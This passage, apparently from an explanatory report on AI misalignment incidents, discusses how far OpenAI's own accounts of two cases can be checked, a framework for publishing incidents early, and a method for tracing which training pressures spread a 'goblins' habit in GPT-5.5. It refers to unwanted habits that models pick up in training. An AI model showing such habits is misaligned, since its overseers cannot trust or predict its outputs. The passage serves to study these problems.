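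OpenAI is the main source for both cases, and outsiders cannot check its explanations without the reward scores, the training data or the absolute rates. The company has an interest in presenting a problem as understood and fixed, although it also admits to unflattering errors. Published incidents may also be unrepresentative if companies prefer to write about those they have solved. A framework that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 could reduce this bias. Pearl (2026) reports in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* that the company now aims to publish misalignment incidents soon after observing them, even if it has not fully explained or mitigated them.

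Developers may also get better at identifying which part of training caused a habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements during GPT-5.5's training might have shown how much of the increase in goblins came from reinforcement learning and how much was already present after fine-tuning.
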